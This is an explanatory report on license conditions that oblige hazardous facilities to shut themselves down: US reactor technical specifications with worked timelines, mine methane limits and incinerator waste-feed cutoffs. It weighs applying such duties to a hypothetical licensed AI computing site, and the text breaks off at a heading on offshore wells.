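# License conditions that oblige a hazardous facility to shut itself down, and whether they could bind AI compute operators

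## What a self-executing shutdown duty is

A self-executing shutdown duty is a license condition that obliges the operator of a hazardous facility to stop once a stated event occurs, without an order from the regulator. The best-developed example applies to US nuclear power reactors. Suppose a crew running its reactor at full power finds that a safety pump and its backup have both failed. Each pump belongs to a "train", a set of equipment able to do the safety job alone, and the license requires two working trains. If the license makes no allowance for losing both, as is the case for some systems, the crew has one hour to begin shutting down. It must do so without being told to by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, which may well not know about the failures.

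The hour comes from LCO 3.0.3, a standard clause in the technical specifications, the part of a US reactor license that sets operating limits and the actions required when the plant does not meet them. An LCO, or limiting condition for operation, is the lowest level of working equipment or performance at which a reactor may keep running normally. Most LCOs come with fallback steps, and LCO 3.0.3 covers cases those steps do not resolve. Slides by the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that drafts changes to the standard text, list three: the crew has not carried out the fallback steps, the license provides none for the situation, or the steps direct the crew to LCO 3.0.3. According to an NRC document on redundant trains, finding both inoperable usually leads to either a default shutdown or entry into LCO 3.0.3.

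### The six parts

A complete duty of this kind has six parts, and the reactor case contains all of them.

- The trigger is the event or measured state that starts the duty. Here it is the loss of both trains, which the crew can establish by testing the equipment.
- The clock is the time the operator has. In the TSTF version of the clause the crew must start within one hour and then meet a series of deadlines, the last of them at 37 hours.
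- The end state is the condition the facility must reach. For the reactor it is any operating mode in which the LCO in question no longer applies.
- The exit is whatever releases the operator from the duty. If the crew repairs a train partway through, and the license permits running in that condition, it need not finish the shutdown.
- The notice tells the regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the operator at most four hours, counted from the start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require.
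- The record explains the event afterwards. Where the event calls for a formal written report, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* obliges a power reactor's operator to keep the supporting records for three years.

Leaving out any of these parts would seriously weaken the duty. Without a required end state, an operator could lower its output slightly and claim to have complied. Without an exit condition, a crew that fixes the fault in twenty minutes would not know whether it may stop the shutdown. The four-hour deadline for notifying the NRC starts when the shutdown begins, so the operator is reporting a shutdown already under way rather than asking permission for one.

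The notice is also the part most likely to change. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to cut back the rule on immediate notifications. In *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, Pham (2025) then announced that the NRC would not cite operators for certain violations of its non-emergency reporting requirements. A wider proposal followed in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists its contents, which include new requirements for reporting non-emergency events and reduced routine reporting and recordkeeping. The obligations to shut down and to telephone are in different sections of the rules, so a regulator can loosen one without changing the other.

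### Orders, trips and promises

A self-executing shutdown duty differs from a regulator's order to stop, though people confuse the two. With a self-executing duty, the agency decides which circumstances will require a shutdown when it writes the license. Before the agency can issue an order, someone has to bring it the facts, and it has to judge them serious enough to act on. The operator may then dispute that judgment. A regulator would still want the power to give orders, since no license foresees everything.

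An automatic trip is also different from a shutdown duty. In an automatic trip, a protective device senses that a variable is out of bounds and shuts the reactor down without human action. Crews can also trip a reactor by hand, as operators did at Palo Verde Unit 2 in March 2026 during an event with more than 15 minutes of coolant leakage, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 02, 2026* (2026). Either kind of trip is a physical action on the reactor, whereas the duty is a legal obligation on the people who run it. The duty also covers conditions that no protective device would react to, such as a failed backup pump in a plant that is otherwise running normally. Section 50.36 connects the two. It requires automatic devices to be set so that they correct an abnormal situation before the plant passes a safety limit. If the crew determines that the automatic system does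 not function as required, the operator must take appropriate action, which may include shutting down.

A company can also voluntarily publish a policy of halting under stated conditions, with a trigger and deadline as exact as those in any license. But it can rewrite that policy at any time before the trigger occurs. Reactor operators, by contrast, cannot change their technical specifications without the NRC's prior approval (Federal Register, 1995).

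### What 10 CFR 50.36 requires

The governing rule is section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36). Anyone who applies to operate a reactor must propose technical specifications and summarize the reasons for them, though the reasons do not become part of the specifications. Once the NRC approves the specifications, they become an attachment to the operating license, according to the NRC training manual *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*. Besides safety limits and LCOs, they must cover surveillance requirements (scheduled tests and inspections to check that required equipment works), design features, and administrative matters such as procedures and recordkeeping.

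The duty to stop has two tiers. The stricter one concerns safety limits, which are bounds on important process variables, such as pressure, set to protect the physical barriers that contain the radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator has no option but to shut it down. The operator must also notify the NRC, review what happened and record the cause, and may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.

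The operator has more options when an LCO is not met than when a safety limit is exceeded. It must shut down or follow whatever remedial action the technical specifications permit until it can meet the condition again, and section 50.36 does not require the NRC's permission to restart. This difference is reasonable because a barrier may already be damaged once a safety limit is exceeded, while an unmet LCO means the plant has lost some of its protection but does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

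A remedy can be quite narrow, stopping only certain activities and leaving the rest of the plant alone. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025* (2025) describes a plant where one of two air-conditioning trains for the control room was out for planned maintenance when the other became inoperable. For ten minutes, both trains of the control room's emergency ventilation were also inoperable. The specifications called for the crew to suspend fuel movement and any alteration of the reactor core, and the crew did so when it discovered the condition.

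Section 50.36 also covers fuel reprocessing plants, and its wording for them is relevant to anyone drafting a license condition for a site that does several jobs at once, because it allows a partial shutdown. When such a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must take the corrective action stated in the specifications or shut down the affected part of the process, and the entire process if required, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety."

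The numbers in the limits come from the plant's safety analysis report, the applicant's study of how the plant would behave in accidents. The analysts assume certain starting conditions and working equipment, and show that the plant would then stay safe. The technical specifications require the operator to keep to those assumptions. For example, the NRC manual explains that if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the license imposes a limit of 1,325. If a license designates no technical specifications, section 50.36 treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications. An industry without a comparable analysis can copy the form of these limits, but it would need another source for the numbers.

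The legal basis is section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes technical specifications part of every operating license. The NRC's predecessor issued section 50.36 on December 17, 1968. For decades the rule lacked clear criteria for what belonged in the specifications, and they grew to include essentially every NRC requirement on running a plant. Applications to amend them increased several-fold. In a 1995 Federal Register notice, the NRC conceded that the volume of the specifications had diverted the attention of its staff and plant operators from the more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety."

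Fixing the specifications took more than a decade. A 1982 proposal would have split them into a binding class and a supplemental class that operators could mostly change on their own, but the NRC deferred it, partly because nobody could define the dividing line. The agency tried out three criteria in an interim policy in 1987, added a fourth in 1993, and published all four as an amendment to section 50.36 on July 19, 1995. The criteria cover the instruments, starting conditions and equipment that the safety case depends on, plus whatever experience or risk studies have shown to matter. In the same notice, the NRC endorsed a 1979 reading by one of its appeal boards, in a case about the Trojan plant in Oregon. That reading reserved technical specifications for conditions needed to head off an immediate threat to public health and safety, and a drafter of similar license conditions should likewise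 keep the list short.

Section 50.36 may change. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would rewrite much of the surrounding regulation, though its summary of major provisions includes no change to that section. Marlin (2026), in *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, reported that the final version was expected in December 2026.

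### What a large AI computing site does

A large AI computing site is a data center full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best-known type is the data-center GPU. These sites do two main kinds of work, training and serving. In training, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months on a single model, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it (its weights) to improve its performance on a huge body of data. In serving, also called inference, accelerators run a finished model to answer customers' requests, each of which may take seconds or, for a long task, hours. Training runs break down often enough that operators save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume. If a site saves one every hour, a sudden stop loses at most about an hour of training. A sudden stop in serving cuts off whoever is using the model at that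 moment. Neither kind of stop erases the model, because its weights remain in storage.

The example site is an invented facility of this kind. It has 100,000 accelerators and draws 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. It trains one frontier model, meaning a model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, and serves other models to customers. It operates under a compute license, a government license to run a large AI computing facility. The license and all its conditions are hypothetical.

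### Why have such a duty, and the main doubt about it

The most obvious reason to make the duty self-executing is speed. The ventilation fault described above lasted ten minutes, and the plant reported it under a rule that allows eight hours. If the plant had waited for an agency to learn of the fault and deliberate, an order to stop moving fuel would almost certainly have come too late.

The operator also knows more than the regulator, because its staff read the instruments, test the equipment and are on site around the clock. The NRC posts resident inspectors at power plants, but even they often learn of a fault from the crew.

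For a new technology, the strongest reason for a self-executing duty is that the parties argue about what counts as dangerous in advance, when they settle the license. A regulator who wants to order a running facility to stop has to argue that it is dangerous now, against an owner who has better data and would lose money every hour the facility is shut. Under a self-executing duty, the only question at that point is whether the event stated in the license has occurred. If that event is the failure of two pumps, the crew does not have to show that an accident is likely before shutting down.

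A fixed rule will sometimes stop a facility that could safely have kept running, and shutting down a reactor carries its own risks. The NRC document on redundant trains describes an alternative that would, for most of the systems it covers, give crews 24 hours to restore a train they had unexpectedly lost. The purpose of the 24 hours is to avoid the risk of an immediate controlled shutdown.

The main doubt is that the operator, which pays for the shutdown, also decides whether the trigger has occurred. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025) records a case in which an operator declared its high-pressure coolant injection system inoperable. This system pumps water into the reactor in an emergency and has no second train. The operator notified the NRC and entered the relevant LCOs, then retracted the notification after reviewing the matter again. The retraction may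 well have been correct. Still, the operator made both judgments itself, and a less scrupulous one could decide from the start that the system was operable and never notify the NRC.

Even an honest operator can miss a fault. *Special Inspection Ordered for IL Nuclear Plant* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC began a special inspection at the Dresden plant in Illinois in October 2026, after staff found a corroded battery connection that broke during maintenance. The battery is part of a backup power system for equipment used to shut the reactor down safely. The NRC saw no effect on public health and safety, but it was concerned that routine checks by the operator, Constellation Energy, had not found the damage and that other nuclear plants had had similar trouble with their batteries.

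## How a reactor license forces a shutdown, hour by hour

A US reactor crew finds its shutdown deadlines in a set of tables. The NRC publishes model tables for each main family of reactor designs, and each plant adapts the model to its own equipment. The model for Westinghouse-designed plants is *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (NUREG-1431, Revision 5, September 2021). These plants are pressurized-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel under enough pressure that it does not boil.

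Each plant is bound only by its own version of the model. According to the NRC's training manual, square brackets in the model mark values and equipment that vary from plant to plant, so a crew may work to slightly different figures. A second volume, the Bases, gives the reasons for each requirement, and the manual tells trainees always to consult it before deciding how a requirement applies.

### The operating modes

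A reactor can be shut down to different degrees, so the specifications define six modes, and each shutdown deadline refers to one of them. The definitions rely partly on the effective multiplication factor, k-eff, which is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction sustains itself when k-eff is 1 and dies away when it is below 1.

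| Mode | Name | k-eff | Power | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | Any |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | Any |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | – | 350°F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | 200°F or less |
| 6 | Refueling (vessel lid at least partly unbolted) | – | – | – |

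The power figures exclude decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the chain reaction stops. Going from Mode 1 to Mode 3 stops the reaction. Going on to Mode 5 requires cooling the whole system below the ordinary boiling point of water while removing the decay heat, and the deadlines allow much more time for this step.

Every LCO lists the modes in which it applies, so a crew that cannot meet an LCO can usually satisfy the license by taking the reactor to a mode not on the list.

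### One page of the specifications

LCO 3.8.1 concerns alternating-current (AC) power. In Modes 1 to 4 a typical plant needs four working sources: two circuits from the grid, and two diesel generators that start automatically if the grid fails. Under the LCO is a table with three columns. The condition is one particular way of failing to meet the LCO, the required action is what the crew must then do, and the completion time is how long it has. With only the main action in each row, the table looks like this:

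| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One grid circuit inoperable | Restore it | 72 hours |
| B. One diesel inoperable | Restore it | 72 hours |
| C. Two grid circuits inoperable | Restore one | 24 hours |
| D. One grid circuit and one diesel inoperable | Restore either | 12 hours |
| E. Two diesels inoperable | Restore one | 2 hours |
| F. One automatic load sequencer inoperable (it connects equipment to the diesels in order) | Restore it | 12 hours |
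| G. Crew has not completed an action under A to F in time | Be in Mode 3, and be in Mode 4 | 6 hours, and 12 hours |
| H. Three or more AC sources inoperable | Enter LCO 3.0.3 | Immediately |

Most rows of the full table list several actions joined by AND or OR. The crew must do all the actions joined by AND but may choose between those joined by OR, and indentation shows how the choices are nested. "Immediately" is defined to mean that the crew should act without delay and in a controlled manner.

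Row G of the table requires the crew to shut the reactor down. It applies if they miss the repair deadline in any row above it, whatever equipment that row covers, and it sets a deadline for the shutdown.

Under the single failure criterion, a reactor's safety functions must survive the failure of any one component. A plant with one diesel out no longer meets this design rule. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all power reactor operators better known as Generic Letter 80-30, describes the time allowed for repair as a temporary relaxation of the rule, limited with the overall reliability of the system in mind. This is consistent with the table, where the allowed times get shorter as the plant loses more power sources. The shortest, two hours, is for losing both diesels, which would leave the plant with no AC source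 if the grid then failed.

Some plants have also adopted a program that lets them use a risk model to calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days. This option appears in most of the repair rows in the model table, but not in the row for the loss of both diesels.

### One diesel generator out of service

Suppose that at 08:00 on a Monday a crew runs the monthly start test on diesel A and the engine does not start. The senior operator on shift declares the diesel inoperable, and the plant is in row B. The reactor stays at full power while these deadlines run:

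- By 09:00 on Monday the crew must check that both grid circuits are correctly connected and live. It repeats the check every 8 hours.
- By 08:00 on Tuesday it must rule out a shared fault in diesel B, either by establishing the cause of the failure or by starting B as a test.
- By 08:00 on Thursday, 72 hours after the declaration, it must have diesel A working.
- If it does not, row G applies and the reactor must be in Mode 3 by 14:00 on Thursday.
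- The reactor must be in Mode 4 by 20:00 the same day.

The 6-hour and 12-hour deadlines both count from 08:00 on Thursday, so they are not added together. A crew that reaches Mode 3 early, at 11:00, has nine hours left to reach Mode 4. At the slowest pace the license allows, the chain reaction stops 78 hours after the declaration.

Row B contains one more action, which applies only if other equipment is also out of service. Suppose a pump relies on diesel A for backup power, and its twin on the other train is out of service. Within four hours of discovering that combination, the crew must declare the first pump inoperable too, even though nothing is wrong with it. Both pumps then count as inoperable, and the specification for that pump system may set a much shorter deadline than 72 hours.

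The more familiar shutdown pattern is Mode 3 within 6 hours and Mode 5 within 36, which would require the plant in the diesel case to reach cold shutdown by 20:00 on Friday. Revision 5 still uses this pattern in its general examples, but for AC power the required shutdown ends at Mode 4, where LCO 3.8.1 still applies. According to an NRC evaluation of such changes, this is partly because moving from Mode 4 to Mode 5 raises the chance of losing cooling, and cooling in Mode 5 depends on AC power if the grid fails.

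Diesel B fails at 10:00 on Wednesday, while A is still disassembled. Row E gives the crew until noon to restore one of them. If the crew cannot, the reactor must be in Mode 3 by 18:00 and in Mode 4 by midnight.

Now suppose the crew gets A running at 11:30. Only B is still broken, so the plant is back in row B, where the 72-hour clock still counts from Monday morning. The crew may add 24 hours, which moves the deadline to 08:00 on Friday, provided that diesel B is never out for more than 72 hours in total. If the crew had repaired B instead, the Thursday deadline would have stood. Without a rule like this, an operator could keep the reactor running through a series of overlapping faults, each with a new clock.

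The rule has a gap, which the NRC acknowledges in the model's worked examples. If a table has one row for each of two systems and another for both together, a crew could move between the rows and run the plant indefinitely without ever meeting the LCO. The model requires the plant to limit the total time through administrative controls instead of adding another clock.

### When the clock starts

Unless a specification provides otherwise, a completion time runs from discovery, meaning the moment when a senior licensed operator on the shift crew who is responsible for plant operations determines that the LCO is not met. Diesel A may have been unable to start for weeks before Monday's test, but those weeks do not shorten the 72 hours. Section 1.3 of the model, which contains this rule, sets no deadline for making the determination. When the TSTF proposed to clarify "time of discovery", the NRC's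 staff called the phrase inherently confusing and recommended "discovery" alone.

The operator must decide whether the equipment is operable. A system is operable only if it can perform its specified safety function and everything it needs for that function, such as controls, power, cooling water and lubrication, can also perform its supporting function. A diesel engine in perfect order is still inoperable if its cooling pump has failed.

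Taken literally, the definition would make every pump that relies on diesel A inoperable whenever the diesel is. Under the 1980 letter, only the diesel's own 72-hour limit applied, as long as the normal power supply and all the redundant equipment were working. The present model has a similar provision for a system that fails its LCO only because a supporting system has failed. The crew usually follows the table for the supporting system alone, but it must also check whether the plant has lost a safety function altogether and, if so, enter the conditions for that loss.

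Some combinations of faults show up only in the records. One train may be out for maintenance when the other fails, and the crew on duty may not have been there when the maintenance began. In 1980 the NRC therefore asked operators to adopt procedures for reviewing plant logs before taking a component out of service and promptly after finding one inoperable.

### What tests and missed tests do to the clock

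Because a clock starts only when a fault is discovered, the surveillance requirements oblige the plant to check for faults regularly. In the model, the crew must test that each diesel generator starts from standby every 31 days and check the grid circuits every 7 days. Plants may instead set these intervals through a separate control program.

If a test fails, the plant does not meet the LCO, so Monday's failed start put it immediately into row B. A fault that someone notices between tests has the same effect, because the NRC distinguishes "performing" a surveillance from "meeting" it. A crew that knows the diesel cannot start has not met the requirement, whether or not it runs the test.

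The license allows for late tests in two ways. First, the crew may exceed the test interval by up to 25%, so a test due every 31 days can wait as long as 38 days and 18 hours. Second, if the crew discovers that it has missed even the extended date, it may delay declaring the LCO unmet while it does the test, for up to 24 hours or the length of the normal interval, whichever is longer. The crew must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and a delay of more than 24 hours requires a risk evaluation. If the equipment fails or the delay runs out, the crew must declare the LCO unmet immediately, and the repair clock starts.

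This delay is generous for a monthly test. If a crew discovers 45 days after the last good start of diesel A that it has missed the next test, it has up to 31 more days to do it, so tests that should be about a month apart could be 76 days apart. A diesel that broke just after the first test could stay broken for nearly eleven weeks before the 72 hours began. The delay was once much shorter. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, it was 24 hours until the NRC approved the operator's 2002 application for the longer version, with its risk evaluation.

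### The default rule, LCO 3.0.3

The AC power table has a row for every number of lost sources, but many tables are less complete. The 1980 letter explains that specifications mostly deal with one component or train being out at a time, because there are too many possible combinations to list. LCO 3.0.3 covers the cases they omit, so that no combination of failures can leave a plant running unprotected for long.

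Crews seldom enter it by failing to carry out the steps in a table, since most tables now end with a row like G. It is also unusual for a table to have no row for the situation, except where both trains of a pumped-water system are out, as Murry (2020), in *Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3*, a set of slides for the TSTF, explained. Other tables have a row that sends the crew there directly. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, a draft TSTF proposal to amend the clause, listed those rows. At Westinghouse plants they cover the loss of:

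- all the required instruments for detecting coolant leaks;
- two or more accumulators, the tanks that inject water into the reactor if its pressure falls;
- so much of the emergency core cooling that what remains cannot deliver the flow of one full train;
- both containment spray trains, or any three trains of containment spray and cooling;
- three or more recirculation spray subsystems, at plants that have them;
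- both trains of the control room's emergency filtration, unless the cause is a breach in the room's boundary, or both trains of its emergency cooling;
- three or more AC sources;
- two or more parts of the electrical distribution system, where this disables a function.

Mann says only the last of these affects the plant's normal operation. The rest is mainly standby or monitoring equipment, and a reactor at full power would run just as smoothly without it.

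Take containment spray, which cools the air inside the reactor building after an accident. One train is already under repair when, at 14:00 on a Tuesday, the crew finds that the other does not work either. The deadlines are:

- 15:00 on Tuesday (1 hour) to begin the shutdown;
- 21:00 on Tuesday (7 hours) to be in Mode 3;
- 03:00 on Wednesday (13 hours) to be in Mode 4;
- 03:00 on Thursday (37 hours) to be in Mode 5.

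All four deadlines run from 14:00 on Tuesday. The last three are the usual 6, 12 and 36 hours plus one hour for preparation. The crew has much less time if it finds the reactor beyond a safety limit while in Mode 1 or 2. It must then bring the variable back within bounds and be in Mode 3 within one hour.

If one spray train is working again by 18:00 on Tuesday, only one is still out, so the duty under LCO 3.0.3 ends and the crew can continue under the repair time allowed for a single train out. That time has been running since the first train went out, including while LCO 3.0.3 applied. If it has already expired, the crew must follow the shutdown steps in the spray table, with deadlines counted from when it expired.

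Suppose the repair is finished at 23:00, with the reactor already in Mode 3 and one train still out. Another general clause, LCO 3.0.4, restricts the return to power. The crew may move up into a mode where an LCO applies and is not met only if the table permits unlimited operation in that state, a specific allowance exists, or a prior risk assessment finds the move acceptable.

One exception to LCO 3.0.3 concerns auxiliary feedwater, which removes heat from the reactor when the normal water supply to the steam generators is unavailable. If every auxiliary feedwater pump is inoperable, the specifications suspend all requirements to change mode until one train works again, because a forced shutdown could leave the plant less safe.

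### Where the preparation hour came from

The first standard version of LCO 3.0.3, from 1975, allowed no preparation time. A pressurized-water reactor had to reach hot standby within one hour. The other main US type, the boiling-water reactor, had six hours to reach hot shutdown. In 1980 the standard text changed to its present form for pressurized-water plants, with an hour to begin and six more to reach Mode 3. According to Murry, the Bases justified the added hour as time for the crew to prepare an orderly shutdown and coordinate with the load dispatcher, who had to keep the grid stable while a large power station disconnected.

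The text of Generic Letter 80-30 does not support Mann's claim that it introduced the change. The model clause that the NRC enclosed on April 10, 1980 still required hot standby within one hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30. The preparation hour must have come from another revision, which Murry dates to the same year. The NRC sent the letter because it had found that operators might be misunderstanding the word "operable", and it asked every plant to propose, within 30 days, the definition and the general clauses for its own license.

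The letter's three periods add up to 37 hours, the same total as today. The change therefore gave crews six more hours to stop the chain reaction but kept the same deadline for cooling the reactor.

A crew can do only limited preparation in one hour. Murry compared a scheduled shutdown at an example plant with one under LCO 3.0.3. For the scheduled shutdown, a crew spends a full shift training on a simulator and reviewing procedures. It takes over the control room at 18:00, begins reducing power at 20:00 and trips the reactor at midnight. The nine-person team includes an operations manager and two simulator instructors. Under LCO 3.0.3, the plant uses whoever is available, which at night can mean the minimum staff. If enough people are on site to relieve them, the operators on shift may get about an hour in the simulator before returning to shut down the reactor.

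In this example, lowering power and stopping the reaction takes four hours, well within the six that LCO 3.0.3 allows after the first hour. The crew therefore has to cut only the preparation.

### How often the rules force a shutdown

Technical specifications rarely force a US reactor to shut down. Murry counted 92 such shutdowns from 2010 to 2019 over about 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor for one year), or about one for every eleven reactor-years. Many came at the end of a repair period, like the one at 08:00 on Thursday in the diesel case, so the crew could anticipate them. About a third were immediate. Crews began 15 shutdowns under LCO 3.0.3 in those ten years and completed 7.

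Of the 61 plants in Murry's table, 18 had no required shutdowns and 19 had one. Five plants accounted for 26 of the 92 shutdowns.

A year later Mann reported 52 immediate required shutdowns for 2010 to 2020, again over roughly 1,000 reactor-years. Murry's figure, a third of 92, is about 31. The two may have counted different things as immediate. A reactor would face an immediate required shutdown about once in 19 years on Mann's figure and about once in three decades on Murry's. Mann also found that only about half of the shutdowns begun under LCO 3.0.3 had ended with the reactor shut down, which matches Murry's 7 out of 15.

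Both documents argue for loosening the rule. The TSTF wanted to let crews wait up to 24 hours before starting a shutdown. The Callaway plant in Missouri applied in April 2026 to adopt this change, according to Sierra (2026), in *Callaway Plant, Unit 1*. Mann took the unfinished shutdowns as evidence that, with more time, crews could often fix the problem without disturbing the reactor. That may be right, but the same numbers also fit a rule that is working as intended, since LCO 3.0.3 lets a crew stop the shutdown once it makes the repair, and the approaching deadline gives the crew a strong reason to hurry. Telling which reading is right would require the details of each case. The NRC asked the TSTF for the event data behind its proposal at a meeting in November 2024, according to Honcharik (2024), in *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF*.

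Counts of shutdowns also leave out most of the rule's effect on how plants run. If a crew works through Wednesday night and gets diesel A running by Thursday morning, the crew has complied with the license, but neither count includes the repair.

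## Shutdown duties in mines, incinerators, oil wells and other plants

Like reactor operators, the operators of US coal mines, hazardous waste incinerators, offshore wells and plants that process nuclear fuel have a duty to stop without waiting for an order. British nuclear sites have a looser version of this duty, and a separate license condition lets the regulator order a shutdown. These rules are much shorter than a reactor's technical specifications. The rules for mines, incinerators and faulty well controls allow no time for repairs before the stop, whereas a reactor crew may have 72 hours to fix a diesel generator.

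### Methane in coal mines

Methane seeps out of coal and can explode once it makes up about 5% of the air. US mine operators must act well below that level. The thresholds are in section 75.323 of Title 30, under the heading *Actions for excessive methane* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. There are two steps for the places where miners work and for the intake air, the fresh air on its way to them:

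- At 1.0% methane, electrical equipment in the affected area "shall be deenergized". The crew must also shut off other machinery, adjust the ventilation at once and do no other work there until the level is below 1.0%.
- At 1.5%, everyone "shall be withdrawn from the affected area", except people the Mine Act allows to stay, such as those needed to deal with the gas. The operator must also disconnect the equipment at the power source.

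Monitoring systems that cannot ignite the gas may stay on throughout, so the crew can still see the methane level. Work can resume when the level falls far enough, and the section does not require permission from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator.

The thresholds differ in the return air, which carries gas away from the working areas. Methane at 1.0% normally requires only a change to the ventilation, and work must stop at 1.5%. A mine can skip the 1.0% step in exchange for better protection: it must move at least 27,000 cubic feet of air per minute, monitor methane continuously with an alarm, and constantly spread rock dust, which makes coal dust harder to ignite. For some other return air, including the "bleeder" air that ventilates worked-out areas, the section sets a maximum of 2.0% but does not tell the crew what to do above it. A drafter should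 specify an action for every limit.

An automatic device often works alongside the human duty to shut down. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC, 1996) described one at the Robinson Run mine in West Virginia, which used a longwall, a machine that shears coal along a wide face. When a sensor detected 1% methane, a methane monitor cut the power to all equipment electrically connected to the longwall.

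When a shutdown depends on a person, that person can ignore the reading. Ezel, a website that summarizes the commission's decisions, describes a 1986 ruling against the Helen Mining Company. Methane in one entry of its Homer City Mine had reached 1.7 to 1.9%. The foreman knew, but did not cut the power or withdraw the miners. The breach was still easy to establish, because the judge only had to compare the reading with the fixed threshold of 1.5%.

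### The Upper Big Branch explosion

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, killed 29 miners and injured two. In MSHA's investigation report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, Page, Watkins and colleagues concluded that methane had ignited and then set off a much larger explosion of coal dust.

About two months earlier, the mine's superintendent, Gary May, had ordered an electrician to "bridge" a methane monitor, meaning to rewire it so it could no longer stop the machine it protected. Mining Monthly's *Feds charge UBB superintendent conspiracy* dates the order to February 2010. Public broadcaster GBH's *Massey Mine Boss Pleads Guilty As Feds Target Execs* (2012) reports that the monitor was faulty and kept stopping the machine unnecessarily. May then had the crews continue mining without it.

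May pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede MSHA's enforcement between February 2008 and the day of the explosion, according to the Justice Department's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Pleads Guilty to Felony Conspiracy* (2012). A federal court sentenced him to 21 months in prison and fined him $20,000, as GBH's *Massey Mine Boss Sentenced, Feds Toughen Mine Safety Rule* (2013) reported.

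There is no evidence that the bridged monitor caused the explosion, because it was on a different machine. The Associated Press (2014) reported that tests on the monitors from the longwall near the blast found no tampering. Former employees had claimed that bridging was routine at Massey, which the company denied.

The problem at the longwall was that nobody detected the gas. An independent panel appointed by the governor found that two workers had noticed stagnant air that day and told their foreman, who did not respond. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the foreman had also skipped the inspection due before the shift and had not given them the gas detector that MSHA's rules required. The state's own report found that methane had apparently collected behind the longwall's roof supports, where a nearby roof fall blocked the airflow and kept the gas from being detected, according to the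 Associated Press (2012). Massey argued that a sudden inrush of gas from a crack in the floor had overwhelmed every safety system. The state agreed that the crack was probably a major source of gas but rejected the rest of that theory.

The methane may well have passed the legal threshold before the explosion, but without a reading nobody knew that the duty to stop applied. A trigger based on a measurement therefore needs rules on where the sensors go and who must check them.

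The mine's records would not have revealed the problem either. Page and colleagues found that the company kept two sets of books and left some hazards out of the set that inspectors could see. Staff also warned the crews underground when inspectors arrived. Managers told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk, and MSHA received no complaints from them in about four years.

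### Cutting off the feed to an incinerator

An incinerator that runs too cool or takes in waste too quickly can release toxic compounds from its stack. The older federal rule, section 264.345 of Title 40, imposes two duties. According to FindLaw's *Operating requirements*, a working system must "automatically cut off waste feed" when operating conditions leave the permit's limits, and the incinerator "must cease operation" when changes in the waste, the design or the operating conditions exceed those limits. The second duty covers changes that instruments might not register, such as modifications to the furnace.

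Most of the older rule gives way once an incinerator meets newer air pollution standards, though J. J. Keller's *Applicability* lists parts that can still apply during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. The newer duty is in section 63.1206, under the heading *When and how must you comply with the standards and operating requirements?* in the eCFR. The plant must have a system that "immediately and automatically cuts off the hazardous waste feed" in any of these cases:

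- an operating value, the chamber pressure or a continuously monitored emission exceeds its limit;
- a detector for an operating value reaches the top of its range;
- a required monitor malfunctions;
- any component of the cutoff system fails.

Because of the last two, an operator cannot lawfully keep feeding waste while its instruments are broken. The operator must test the system every week, or every month if it documents that weekly tests would unduly disrupt operations and that less frequent tests are adequate.

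The operator sets limits for everyday running by measuring emissions at the plant under demanding conditions, in a performance test. An industry without a reactor-style safety analysis could set its limits the same way, provided that it can safely produce and measure the harm in a test.

Only the waste feed has to stop. The furnace can keep burning other fuel, and the operator must keep sending the gases through the pollution controls while any waste remains in the chamber. The operator must also keep monitoring, and may restart the feed without asking the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once all values are back within limits. If the waste can be pumped, the operator may reduce the feed gradually over as much as one minute, but must stop it immediately if the chamber is too cool, the feed is too fast or the firing system is outside its limits.

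If the automatic cutoff does not work, the operator has broken the rule and must stop the feed by other means "as quickly as possible". If the plant exceeds its limits ten times within 60 days while waste is still in the chamber, the operator has five days to send the EPA a written report on the causes and the corrective measures, even if the cutoff worked each time.

The rule is more lenient during malfunctions. The cutoff must still operate, but exceeding a limit is not a violation if the operator took the precautions and corrective steps in its malfunction plan. Until recently, only operators that chose a particular compliance option had to get this plan approved. The EPA amended the standards in June 2026, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026), and existing plants then had until November 30 to submit their plans for review.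 The EPA can now influence which precautions and steps an operator must take to use this defense.

### Failed equipment on offshore wells

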